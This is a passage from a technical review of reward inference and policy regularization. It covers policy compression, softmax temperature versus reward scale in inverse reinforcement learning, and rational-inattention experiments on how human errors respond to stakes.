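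In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) tested these predictions on 200 people recruited online. Participants saw one of three images at a time and learned from feedback which of three keys to press, usually with two seconds to respond. Each of the three tasks compared a control block with a block designed to produce or strengthen a habit. The researchers randomised which keys were correct, so a general preference for one key could not explain the results.

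In Task 1, each image had one best key and two worse keys that were equally likely to earn a reward. In the test block, one image appeared 90 times and the other two 30 times each, so its best key became the most frequent response overall. When people made a mistake on one of the rarer images, they chose this key more often than the equally bad alternative. Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation, was 0.25 for one of these images and 0.15 for the other. People showed no such preference in the control block, where all images were equally common.

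Task 2 made one key a more common choice by making it useful for more images. In the test block, this key always earned a reward for all three images. For two of the images, a second key also always earned a reward. People preferred the shared key for both of those images, with effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.34. They earned more than in the control block, even though their policies were simpler.

Plain softmax cannot produce either preference, because it gives equally rewarded keys the same probability for an image, no matter how often a person presses them for other images. Sparsemax and any other penalty that treats actions alike have the same limitation. A fixed KL default could favour one key, but it would have to favour the right key for each participant before she learned the task.

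Part of the Task 2 result has a simpler explanation. A person who tries the shared key first on a new image always earns a reward, so she may never find out that another key works too. Her preference would then reflect which key she tried first, even if paying attention to the image took no continuing effort. This explanation still requires her to carry a tendency over from one image to another, which a softmax learner that treats each image separately doesn't do.

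These two tasks provide little evidence about mistakes that reduce reward. In Task 1 the habit affected which of two equally bad keys people pressed, and in Task 2 it did not reduce their reward. Task 3 tested something closer to an ordinary error. Two of the three images shared a best key, as the cat and the dog do in the example, and people had either two seconds or one second to respond. With one second, they pressed the shared key more often for the image where it was wrong than they did with two (effect size 0.32). Mistakes in the opposite direction, on the two images that shared a key, did not change significantly. The example produces the same pattern when the temperature rises from 0.5 to 1. Time pressure also reduced policy complexity and average reward, with effect sizes of about 0.5 each.

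Lai and Gershman explain the effect of time pressure by comparing a policy to a code. The more an action depends on the situation, the more information a person has to decode before acting. Across the three tasks, people with more complex policies took longer to respond, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) extends the idea to tasks with many steps. Their program updates its default after every action, and its predicted response time in a state rises with the divergence between its policy there and that default. Wu and Sims tested only simulated learners, in grid worlds. A stronger penalty made responses faster overall, but they remained slow beside cliffs and holes, where a habitual move could be disastrous.

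### How well the learned default fits

Lai and Gershman's experiments show that people carry action frequencies over from one situation to another, but how they do so is less clear. Lai and Gershman fitted several versions of the model, some with a constant temperature and others in which the temperature adjusts to a limit on complexity or to a target level of reward. The scores were too close to identify the best version, but they preferred the one that combines a limit and a target because its simulated learning curves looked most like the data.

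All of these versions scored better than models without a complexity penalty. But the comparison used choices and response times together, and the rival models predicted response times differently, as a race between the possible actions. Some of their disadvantage may come from this difference. The preference between equally rewarded keys is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how the models predict response times.

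Most participants also earned less than the best possible reward for the complexity of their policies. A bias toward frequent actions cannot explain this gap, because the best policy already includes it. Lai and Gershman suggest that other kinds of repetition may contribute, such as a tendency to repeat recent key presses. The earlier *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* (Gershman and Lai, 2021) found a similar gap in 49 patients and 36 healthy controls, largest among people with the simplest policies. In the fitted model, the rate at which the default follows a person's choices was close to zero for most participants, so their estimated default stayed near uniform and the model was almost the same as softmax. The effect of action frequency may be hard to detect unless an experiment makes some actions much more common than others.

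Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, proposes a different kind of habit. She reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants, most of whom learned which of three keys went with each of up to six images. With six images, people were often no better at avoiding a mistake they had already made than at avoiding a new one. Her best model combines a short-lived working memory with a slow process that strengthens whichever key a person presses for an image, whether or not it earns a reward. Adding a policy-compression term did not improve the fit or explain the repeated mistakes. That term used the average probability of each key, whereas Lai and Gershman's rule uses its logarithm, so this was not an exact test of their model. Collins's models also included a tendency to repeat the last key press, which could account for some of the same effect.

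These two kinds of habit affect reward inference differently. If the cat-dog-bird demonstrator has a general habit of pressing J, an observer who assumes softmax at temperature 0.5 concludes that K beats J by only 0.53 for birds and that J beats K by 1.47 for cats, when both differences are actually 1. An observer who knows the demonstrator's rule can correct this by subtracting the logarithm of each key's overall frequency. This requires a record of all the situations in their usual proportions, because a default estimated from bird trials alone would make J and K look equally good. Collins's habit is harder to remove because it is specific to each image, so it affects the same choice frequencies the observer uses to infer that image's rewards.

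### Choosing among seven keys

People rarely consider every possible action in everyday life. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) add this to the model by assuming that a person first narrows the options to a consideration set and then follows the best policy of limited complexity within it. They compute that policy by deleting the actions outside the set and running the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on the rest. A small set limits how complex the policy can be, and the reward lost by using one usually grows with the policy's complexity.

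The researchers tested the model with six images and seven keys. Each image had its own correct number key, which earned 1 point. Participants lost 0.18 points for pressing any of the other five number keys. The seventh key was safe and earned 0.2 points for every image. They told participants which key went with which image before the test. Each participant then completed three blocks of 96 trials, with deadlines of 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds in random order. Participants lost 1 point for missing a deadline.

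The analysis includes 75 of the 101 people recruited. It excludes the other 26 because they missed the deadline at least 20 times during the test. This exclusion makes the data cleaner but probably removes many of the people whom time pressure affected most.

With longer deadlines, participants used more complex policies, pressed more of the keys, relied less on the safe key and earned more. The correlation between policy complexity and the number of keys used was 0.67. Part of this correlation is mathematically unavoidable, because a person who uses only two keys cannot have a policy complexity above 1 bit. But within the range that each number of keys allows, complexity was mostly in the lower part for people who used two keys and mostly in the upper part for those who used six. Liu and Gershman interpret this as evidence that people adjust complexity and the number of keys together.

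Thirteen participants did far worse than policy compression predicts. They used six or seven keys but had low policy complexity, so their choices depended little on the image. They averaged 0.15 points or less per trial, although they could have earned 0.2 by always pressing the safe key. Under policy compression, a person who largely ignores the image should rely on that key. Softmax at a temperature of 2 describes this group better, since it produces choices across all seven keys and an average of about 0.14 points.

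Liu and Gershman suggest that these participants had learned the rewards inaccurately. In their simulations, adding random errors to the values pushed performance at low complexity well below the best possible level, and in extreme cases considering more keys made performance worse. Inattention or random pressing could produce similar results. The main findings held without these 13 people, but an observer inferring rewards cannot simply exclude a sixth of the demonstrators.

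### What unused actions show about the penalty

In this experiment, the fact that some participants used only some of the keys doesn't support sparse regularizers such as sparsemax, which give bad actions a probability of zero. Sparsemax always gives the best action in a state the highest probability, and each number key is the best response to one of the images. A sparsemax demonstrator who knows the rewards would therefore use all six number keys at any temperature. She might leave out the safe key, but participants who used five keys or fewer left out at least one number key.

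A complexity penalty can exclude such an action without a separate narrowing step. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, derive the exact condition. For every action a, the best policy satisfies

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}\ \le\ 1,$$

and the two sides are equal if she ever takes the action. The left side is the factor by which a round of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm multiplies the action's frequency. In the picture example, this factor settles at 0.24 for L, so each further round removes about three quarters of L's remaining probability. The algorithm can also get stuck. If K starts with a probability of zero, multiplying never makes it positive, even if K would be well worth using.

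Under this condition, the demonstrator keeps an action only if it is useful enough across all situations. At a temperature of 0.5, she would never press L even if it earned 0.7 for every picture, because J and K together serve her better. At temperatures above 1.44, she drops K as well, although it is the only correct key for birds. The penalty removes an action from every state or from none, whereas sparsemax can exclude it in one state and keep it in another.

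The complexity penalty alone does not explain how many keys Liu and Gershman's participants used. All six images were equally common and had the same pattern of rewards, so the penalty gives no reason to keep some number keys and drop others. If a person knows the rewards, the best policy always uses the safe key alone, the six number keys, or all seven keys, but some participants used between two and five. A separate narrowing step can explain this, because someone who has time to think about only three number keys might use those and press the safe key for the other images.

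Forgetting gives the same result, because a participant who remembers the correct keys for only three images would also press those three and the safe key, even if she had considered every option. Liu and Gershman could count only the keys people pressed, so their data cannot separate options that never came to mind from options that people considered and rejected. To tell these apart, an experimenter could remind participants of the correct key just before they respond. If they then used a key they had not pressed before, memory or attention would explain the omission better than a low value for that key.

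## Reward scale and temperature: what behaviour cannot separate

The examples so far have treated the temperature as known. An observer knows neither a real person's temperature nor the size of their rewards, and the person's choices depend only on the ratio of reward size to temperature.

The proof is short. Over a sequence of decisions, a policy earns the regularized total

$$J_{r,\tau}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\bigl(r(s_t,a_t)-\tau\,\Omega(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

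Multiplying both the reward and the temperature by a positive number c multiplies every term by c, so

$$J_{cr,\,c\tau}(\pi)=c\,J_{r,\tau}(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

Multiplying the rewards and the temperature by the same positive factor multiplies every policy's total by that factor, so the best policy stays the same. The proof requires only that the penalty depends on the policy and not on the reward. This holds for Shannon entropy, the Tsallis penalties and the KL penalty with a fixed default. It also holds for policy complexity, because the learned default is an average of the demonstrator's choice probabilities. In the running example, doubling the rewards and the temperature gives values of 4, 3 and 0 at temperature 2. Softmax still predicts 57, 35 and 8 percent, and sparsemax still predicts 75, 25 and 0 percent.

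A careless person with strong preferences therefore looks the same as a careful person with weak ones. A driver who hates delays but pays little attention can take the same turns as one who hardly minds delays but checks every sign.

More demonstrations cannot separate reward scale from temperature, because they only measure the policy more precisely, and both explanations predict the same policy. New environments cannot separate them either, because the proof holds for any road network and any discount factor. Two people whose rewards and temperatures differ only by a common factor therefore behave alike in every environment. Cao and colleagues' proof about different environments is consistent with this because it assumes the temperature is known.

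*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption in a method that chooses which environment the demonstrator acts in next. With 100 random mazes available, 20 demonstrations in mazes chosen by one version of the method worked as well as 100 demonstrations spread evenly over the mazes. However, the paper also shows that no number of demonstrations removes the error caused by a wrong temperature.

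### What fixes the scale

Many properties of the reward do not depend on its scale. In the running example, A is the best action at any temperature, and its lead over B is always a third of B's lead over C. The Danish estimate of what an hour is worth to drivers does not depend on the scale either, because it is a ratio of two parts of the same reward.

To estimate the temperature and the reward difference separately, the observer needs something whose value she knows in absolute units. Suppose an experimenter pays the demonstrator a dollar for choosing B, and the log-odds of A over B fall from 0.5 to −1.5. One dollar changes the log-odds by 2, so the temperature is 50 cents, and A was worth 25 cents more than B before the payment. This calculation assumes that the payment leaves the temperature unchanged, which the next section examines. Even then, the observer can't tell whether a demonstrator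 who barely responds to a dollar is careless or doesn't need the money.

Another approach is to have people first act on an assigned reward function that the observer already knows. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proposed this calibration phase in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. In their simulations, five responses to each of four assigned rewards were enough for the observer to infer new rewards about as well as if it had known the true temperature. With real people, this works only if they pursue an assigned goal as carefully as their own.

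Without such information, researchers choose a scale by convention. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) sets the demonstrator's temperature to 1 and measures rewards in units of it. Other researchers fix the size of the reward and estimate the temperature. One version shifts the rewards in each state so that they average zero, then divides them by their root-mean-square size. This turns rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0 at temperature 1 into 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37 at temperature 1.18. The doubled rewards of 4, 3 and 0 at temperature 2 give the same result, so the convention makes the answer unique but still assigns the careless person and the careful one the same temperature.

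### Demonstrators who share a reward

Relative temperatures are easier to estimate. Suppose two drivers, Maya and Ida, have the same reward. Maya takes A, B and C 57, 35 and 8 percent of the time, and Ida takes them 47, 36 and 17 percent of the time. Maya's log-odds are 0.5 for A over B and 2 for A over C. Ida's are 0.25 and 1. Under softmax, Ida's temperature must be twice Maya's. The temperatures themselves could be 1 and 2 with rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, or 10 and 20 with rewards ten times as large.

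The third action also lets the observer test whether the two drivers want the same things. If Ida's log-odds were 0.25 and 1.5, no single ratio to Maya's would fit both, and the observer would have to conclude that the drivers want different things. If one ratio does fit both, Ida may be less careful than Maya, or she may be just as careful and care half as much about everything. To call her careless, the observer has to assume that the two drivers' preferences are equally strong as well as alike.

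*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) extends this to a group of unlabelled demonstrators. Its model has K possible rewards, all of the same size by the convention just described, and H possible temperatures. Each record of behaviour comes from one of the K × H pairs. The algorithm starts from a guess and calculates how likely each pair is to have produced each record. It then adjusts the rewards, the temperatures and the frequency of each pair to fit these probabilities better, and repeats.

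In simulations on a grid of 80 cells with 300 records of 1,000 steps each, the method found the correct number of both rewards and temperatures in 90 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the setting. It also predicted new behaviour slightly better than a model with the same number of groups but a single shared temperature. With two rewards and two temperatures, the typical gain in log-probability was about 0.002 per action, or about 2 over a 1,000-step record.

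Zhu and colleagues prove that, given long enough records, the common-temperature model cannot reproduce the crossed one. This result depends on their convention that all rewards have the same size. If rewards in the common-temperature model could differ in size, it could reproduce every crossed model exactly by giving the careful groups larger rewards, as the scale proof shows. The crossed model's advantage is that it describes twelve groups with only four rewards and three temperatures, whereas the common-temperature model needs twelve separate rewards.

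They applied the method to the autumn migration of 79 white storks, tracked by GPS over 140 bird-years. On a statistical score that penalises extra parameters, the best model had four rewards and three temperatures (0.54, 0.80 and 1.05). Three rewards and three temperatures scored almost as well, but the best model with a single temperature scored much worse. One reward with four temperatures scored about the same as three rewards with one temperature, so differences in noise and differences in preference can, to some extent, explain the same behaviour.

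For four rewards, three temperatures and the 7,893 map cells in the study, the guarantee that behaviour identifies the groups requires records of at least 189,431 steps. The storks' records average 74 steps, so the guarantee does not cover them. The groups could still be right, because the condition is sufficient and may not be necessary.

Young birds tended to belong to a group that headed south-west, and older ones to a group that stayed in the north. Within groups, birds with higher temperatures flew in less consistent directions and tended to be further ahead. The estimated difference in position between the lowest and highest temperatures was about a quarter of the group, although the estimate is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues connect this to earlier research on a flock of 27 young storks, in which the leaders circled irregularly as they searched for rising air and the followers used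 their movements as a guide. If the same explanation holds here, the high temperature reflects useful exploration by the leading birds, and treating it as error would be a mistake.

### When the assumed temperature is wrong

Fixing the temperature wrongly is harmless in the simplest case. If the true temperature is 1 and the observer assumes 2, she infers rewards of 4, 3 and 0, which still rank the actions correctly and in the right proportions. (Choosing the wrong regularizer can distort the reward in ways that no rescaling corrects.)

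*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies two-player zero-sum games in which both players make softmax errors at the same temperature. The log-odds between two of a player's actions equal the difference in their expected payoffs divided by the temperature, so ordinary regression recovers only the payoff parameters divided by the temperature. Separating the two requires knowing the Euclidean norm of the parameter vector.

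The simulated games had ten actions per player, a true temperature of 2 and a parameter vector of length 1, and each method received 10,000 plays.

| Temperature used | Error in the payoff parameters |
|---|---|
| Estimated from the known length | 0.12 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.04 |

Rescaling explains nearly all of the extra error in the last two rows, which Virk and colleagues present as evidence that the temperature must be estimated. Assuming half the true temperature halves the vector, an error of 0.5 in a vector of length 1, and assuming double the temperature doubles it, an error of 1. Virk and colleagues also gave the method in the first row the true length, which is as useful as knowing the true temperature. When they gave it the wrong length, the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the parameters stayed accurate.

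Assuming the wrong temperature can lead to wrong decisions when the inferred reward is combined with a quantity whose scale is fixed. Suppose a navigation service assumes a temperature of 1 and infers that a driver prefers route A to route B by 0.5. It then subtracts a congestion charge of 0.8 from A and recommends B. If her temperature is really 2, in the same units as the charge, she prefers A by 1, so A is still better by 0.2 after the charge.

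An entropy bonus is also an added reward. Suppose a program assumes temperature 1 when the demonstrator's is 2, and so infers rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0. If it then chooses by softmax at temperature 1, it copies her probabilities of 47, 36 and 17 percent. This policy scores 2.50 on the true reward plus entropy at temperature 1, where the maximum is 2.55. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss grows at most with the square of the relative error in the inverse temperature. A program that took the action with the highest inferred reward would lose nothing. Hao and colleagues deal with the problem by stating the new policy's temperature relative to the demonstrator's, so that a temperature of 0.5 means half of hers.

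A prior on the reward also sets a scale. Bayesian IRL starts with this prior and updates it with each observed choice. Suppose the observer's prior for the difference in reward between A and B is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the demonstrator then chooses A once. The most probable difference, combined with the assumed temperature, predicts how often she will choose A in future: 83 percent of the time at a temperature of one third, 60 percent at 1 and 51 percent at 3. If that single choice was a mistake, the observer who assumed the lowest temperature, and so the most careful demonstrator, is furthest from the truth. After 1,000 choices, 800 of them A, all three predictions are within about a percentage point of 80 percent, and only the scale of the inferred reward differs.

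Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in grid worlds. They simulated demonstrators with four levels of randomness, from almost random to optimal, and ran their Bayesian method assuming each level in turn. Overall, assuming slightly too much randomness did less harm than assuming too little, and with few demonstrations the method did best when it assumed more randomness than there was. With more demonstrations, the assumed level explained more of the variation in results, whereas in the example above the assumption matters less as data accumulate. The difference may come from cells that the demonstrator rarely visits, where the prior remains important.

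Ghosal and colleagues had found and explained the same asymmetry in 2022, when many methods set the inverse temperature to 1. When the demonstrator makes a mistake, the probability of her choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed inverse temperature rises. In the running example, the probability of C under the true reward is 8 percent at temperature 1 and about one in 24,000 at temperature 0.2. An observer who is free to shrink the reward can compensate, but Ghosal and colleagues' observer had to choose from 1,000 fixed candidate rewards, so a few mistakes could rule out the right one. Assuming too much randomness spreads belief over more candidates, which makes the observer slower to learn but less likely to be badly wrong.

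### Pooling people and kinds of feedback

Combining data from several sources causes a different problem, because each source has its own scale. Suppose two drivers share a reward in which saving ten minutes is worth 1 and a scenic road is worth 1.5. The observer sees the first driver, whose temperature is 0.5, only at junctions where one road is ten minutes faster, so her log-odds for the faster road are 1/0.5 = 2. The observer sees the second driver, whose temperature is 2, only at junctions where one road is scenic, so her log-odds for the scenic road are 1.5/2 = 0.75. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 for both drivers infers that saving ten minutes is worth 2 and a scenic road is worth 0.75. The observer then recommends the faster road over the scenic one, although both drivers prefer the scenic one, and rescaling the inferred reward does not change this recommendation.

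The same thing can happen when one person gives several kinds of feedback. She may compare two finished routes accurately but be clumsy at steering a robot along the one she prefers. Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating a separate temperature for each kind. They also found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are very noisy, and less informative when they are careful. A wrong temperature can therefore lead a program to request the less informative kind of feedback, as well as to misinterpret the responses.

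Giving each demonstrator a separate temperature is sometimes not enough. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a maximum entropy method with a fixed inverse temperature for each demonstrator can keep a constant error even when the data nearly determine the right answer. In their example, a grid contains 20 portals, and each simulated demonstrator knows about one and walks past the others. The maximum entropy method used the same inverse temperature for every demonstrator, which was reasonable because they were about equally competent. Its average error barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.55, as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. The demonstrators' mistakes come from not knowing about particular portals, and changing the amount of random noise cannot represent that.

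Kim and colleagues instead assume an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses. They keep only the rewards that satisfy every limit, which reduced the error from 0.39 to 0.04. This method makes no assumption about the form of the mistakes, but a limit on lost reward is meaningful only if the reward has a fixed scale, so they require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to one. Using another scale requires changing the limits to match.

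### Why a person has no single temperature

The same temperature implies very different behaviour when the number of actions changes, so it may not be a trait that can be measured once and reused elsewhere. For example, if one action is worth 1 more than each of the others and the person follows softmax at a fixed temperature, they choose the best action less often as the number of actions grows.

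| Number of actions | How often she takes the best one at temperature 1 | Temperature at which she takes it 73 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 1 |
| 10 | 23% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.18 |

A person who is equally accurate with two options and with ten therefore has two different temperatures.

The temperature needed to match a person's behaviour also depends on the length of a time step. Suppose one of two activities gives her 1 more unit of reward per minute. In a model where she chooses once a minute at temperature 1, she picks the better activity 73 percent of the time. If she chooses once a second instead, the difference in reward per choice is only 1/60, and she picks the better activity 50.4 percent of the time. To restore 73 percent, the modeller has to divide the temperature by 60, although nothing about the person has changed.

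The temperature also depends on what the modeller leaves out, such as traffic reports in the model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Even in simulations, inverse temperatures are hard to compare across tasks. Bajgar and colleagues gave their demonstrators an inverse temperature of 3 in a game of landing a spacecraft, where a crash loses 100 points, and 5 in a driving game where the highest possible total is 30. Because the two games score on different scales, the higher number does not mean that the simulated driver is more careful than the simulated pilot.

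Finally, people are more careful in some situations than in others. In *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022) replace the constant weight on entropy with a function learned together with the reward. The modelled demonstrator can then be nearly deterministic in one state and erratic in another, even when the rewards at stake are similar. They report that this method outperformed earlier algorithms on both simulated and human demonstrations.

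More flexible weights make the scale problem worse, however. With one temperature for all states, there is one unknown scale. With a separate temperature τ(s) for each state, the observer can choose any positive temperatures at all and still explain a policy that gives every action some probability, by setting the reward to

$$r(s,a)=\tau(s)\,\ln\pi(a\mid s).$$

With this reward, the soft value of every state is zero, and softmax reproduces the policy exactly. A driver who turns left and right equally often at a junction may be inattentive there, or may not care which way she goes.

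We can infer relative temperatures across states from behaviour only if the reward must follow the same rule in every state. Suppose that turning left adds five minutes at each of two junctions, and that a minute matters equally at both. A driver turns left 10 percent of the time at the first and 30 percent at the second. Her log-odds of taking the quicker road are 2.2 and 0.85, so her temperature is about 2.6 times as high at the second junction. But if the slower road at the second junction is also prettier, and the model leaves out scenery, we will mistake her enjoyment of the view for carelessness.

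## Do mistakes become rarer when more is at stake?

With a fixed temperature, every regularizer covered so far predicts that a demonstrator earns a larger share of the available reward when all rewards grow by the same factor. The argument is the same for each penalty. Suppose she used a better policy at low stakes than at high stakes. Swapping the two policies would increase her total reward without changing the total penalty, so her original choice was not optimal.

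The regularizers differ in how fast mistakes disappear. If the rewards grow by a factor m, softmax gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{m\,[Q(A)-Q(B)]}{\tau},$$

so the log-odds rise in proportion to the stakes, and doubling the stakes squares the odds. A KL penalty with a fixed default adds a constant for habit to this line. Under sparsemax, the gap in probability grows in proportion until the worse action drops out. The table shows how often the demonstrator in the running example fails to take A.

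| Stakes | Softmax | Sparsemax | KL penalty with default 10, 20, 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 43% | 25% | 68% |
| ×2 | 28% | 0% | 46% |
| ×4 | 12% | 0% | 21% |
| ×10 | 0.7% | 0% | 1.3% |

Paid experiments can test these predictions because the experimenter knows the rewards. Choices at one payment level then determine the temperature, so softmax has no free parameter left to fit choices at the other levels.

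### Telling 49 red balls from 51

In *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, Caplin and Dean (2013) showed participants screens of 100 balls, some red and some blue. Each screen had one of two possible numbers of red balls, both equally likely, and participants had to say which. A correct answer earned $2, $10, $20 or $30, and a wrong one earned nothing. Everyone answered 50 questions at each prize, and the experimenters paid out on one question drawn at random. In the easier version, 41 people had to tell 47 red balls from 53. In the harder one, 46 people had to tell 49 from 51. Tasks of this kind have no time limit, so a patient participant can count the balls.

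The theory under test is rational inattention with Shannon's cost, which is κ per unit of mutual information between the screen and what a person learns about it. Because the two screens and the two answers are symmetric, the theory predicts that the person answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−c/κ)), where c is the prize. This is the softmax rule with κ as the temperature.

Accuracy rose with the prize in both versions, but more slowly than the formula predicts. The best-fitting Shannon curves rise from 56 to 97 percent correct in the easier version and from 52 to 79 percent in the harder one. A more flexible cost function fitted far better, and its curves rise only from about 76 to 85 percent in the easier version and from about 61 to 75 percent in the harder one.

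Some of this weak response could arise because people may value $30 at less than fifteen times what they value $2. Caplin and Dean estimated each person's attitude to risk from a separate set of lottery choices. Of 50 participants with usable data, 17 responded significantly too weakly when the prize rose from $2 to $30. Correcting for risk attitudes reduced that number to 13, and two people then responded too strongly.

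Dean and Neligh avoided the problem in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2018, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2023) by paying people in probability points. Each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40, so a person who maximises expected utility values ten points exactly twice as much as five. Fifty-two people each judged whether a screen showed 49 or 51 red balls, 50 times at each of four payment levels. The table compares their errors with the predictions of two models at the parameters Dean and Neligh estimated. The last column gives the softmax temperature that would reproduce each row on its own.

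| Points for a correct answer | Wrong answers | Best-fitting softmax | Generalised entropy | Temperature for this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 48% | 33% | 7 points |
| 40 | 29% | 36% | 28% | 44 points |
| 70 | 28% | 27% | 27% | 74 points |
| 95 | 25% | 21% | 26% | 85 points |

Errors fell by about a quarter when the stakes rose nineteenfold. A softmax model with its temperature fitted to the first row would predict fewer than one error in half a million questions at 95 points.

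Using payments to measure a person's temperature therefore gives wrong results if the temperature changes with the payment. An observer who estimated a temperature of 7 points from the first row, and then saw the answers in the last row without knowing the prize, would conclude that a correct answer was worth 8 points instead of 95. However, only one question in 200 was paid, so a correct answer was worth between 1 and 19 cents on average. People may respond differently to higher stakes, such as when a mistake could get them fired or injured.

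### How much of the slow response comes from averaging

Pooling people with different temperatures makes the group look less responsive to stakes than its members. Suppose half the participants always guess and the other half follow softmax with log-odds of 1 for the correct answer. Together they are right 62 percent of the time. Doubling the stakes doubles the log-odds of the second half and raises the group's accuracy to 69 percent, but the group's log-odds rise by a factor of only 1.7.

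Dean and Neligh's participants did differ this much. Some stayed near 50 percent at every payment, some were almost perfect even for 5 points, and others improved as the payment rose. To avoid averaging across people, Dean and Neligh compared pairs of payment levels within each person. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly weaker response than the Shannon cost implies and 8 a stronger one. This rules out differences between people as the whole explanation, but variation in one person's concentration would flatten her average response in the same way.

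The weaker prediction is that accuracy never falls as payment rises. About 81 percent of participants showed no significant violation of this prediction or of a second condition, that people make sensible use of whatever they have learned.

### Costs that fit better

Dean and Neligh tried two ways of slowing the response. One raises mutual information to a power, which they estimated at 4.2, so that each further bit of information costs much more than the last. The other, which Caplin and Dean had used earlier, replaces Shannon entropy with a family called generalised entropy. Its extra parameter, ρ, equals 1 for Shannon entropy. In the two-screen task, a person with accuracy p then satisfies

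$$c=\frac{\kappa}{\rho-1}\left[(1-p)^{1-\rho}-p^{1-\rho}\right].$$

This is the same condition as for the Tsallis penalties, with order q = 2 − ρ, where softmax has order 1 and sparsemax has order 2. Dean and Neligh estimate ρ at 13.4, and Caplin and Dean estimate it at 7.0. These values correspond to orders of about −11 and −5. They are therefore evidence against sparsemax, which predicts that a moderate rise in stakes eliminates errors.

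Both alternatives fit much better than the Shannon cost. They scored 55 and 56, against 379 for the Shannon cost, on a statistical measure that penalises extra parameters and on which lower is better. The data did not show which of the two alternatives fits better.

The estimated curve fits the four payment levels well, but it is a poor guide to how people behave outside them. At ρ = 13.4, each doubling of the prize cuts the error rate by only about 5 percent of its current level. By this curve, reducing errors from 25 to 10 percent would take a prize of around $6 million, although anyone can reach that accuracy by counting the balls, as a few participants did. The extreme value of ρ may partly reflect a mixture of people who counted, people who guessed and people in between, which no single cost function describes.

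Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, traces the problem to the Shannon cost, under which an extra dollar multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by the same factor whether the difference in payoffs starts at $1 or at $1 million. Csaba proposes a cost based on Rényi divergence, a family of distances between distributions that includes KL divergence as the case α = 1. In the two-screen task, an α below 1 makes errors shrink as a power of the prize instead of exponentially. The paper does not fit the theory to observed choices.

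### When some situations look alike

In another experiment, Dean and Neligh told 23 people that the number of red balls could take any of 8 to 20 values centred on 50, and paid them $10 for correctly saying whether it was in the lower or upper half. Because the payoffs were the same for every number within a half, the Shannon cost predicts the same error rate for a screen with 41 red balls as for one with 50. But accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each ball further from 50.

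Their remedy, from the economists Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford, divides the states into overlapping neighbourhoods and applies a separate penalty for telling states apart within each one. Neighbouring numbers of balls share a small neighbourhood as well as the large one that contains every state, so distinguishing them carries a larger penalty. This change improved the score in this experiment from 485 to 326. When Dean and Neligh fitted this experiment and the payment experiment together, the score was 1,690 with neighbourhoods alone and 647 with neighbourhoods and generalised entropy combined. Both corrections are needed because people's errors depend on the stakes and on how alike the situations are.

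### From learning costs to action penalties

These experiments test a cost of acquiring information. Participants knew what each answer would pay for each possible screen, but they didn't know which screen they were facing. A policy regularizer, as usually used in IRL, instead describes someone who knows her situation but still sometimes takes a worse action.

The difference does not affect the formula in the two-screen task, because the Shannon cost is then the same as policy complexity. People have no reason to favour either answer, so the learned default is even and the prediction reduces to softmax. The results therefore count against a softmax model with a fixed temperature, or a fixed penalty on policy complexity, as a description of choices in this task. They do not show that a driver who can clearly see both roads responds equally weakly to the consequences of a wrong turn. If the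 screen had displayed the number 51 in large print, nearly everyone would presumably have answered correctly for 5 points, but a softmax model with a temperature of 7 points would still predict errors a third of the time.

Action penalties have more trouble explaining the experiment with similar screens. The correct answer was worth $10 on every screen, so the action values were identical at 41 and at 50 red balls. A penalty that depends only on action values and action frequencies must therefore predict equal error rates for the two screens. If a demonstrator might confuse two junctions, the observer needs to model what the demonstrator perceives, because changing the regularizer is not enough.

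Another experiment, with 28 people, also distinguishes the two kinds of model. Option a always paid 50 points. Option b paid slightly more than a on one type of screen and less on the other. People chose b only 28 percent of the time on the screens where it was best, since finding out which type they were seeing was hardly worth the effort. Dean and Neligh then added option c, which paid 100 points on the other type of screen and nothing on the type where b was best. Identifying the screen now mattered, and the share choosing b where it was best doubled to 56 percent. Models that penalize information or policy complexity allow this increase, but softmax and sparsemax applied to known values do not, because under them a new option can only take probability from the existing ones.

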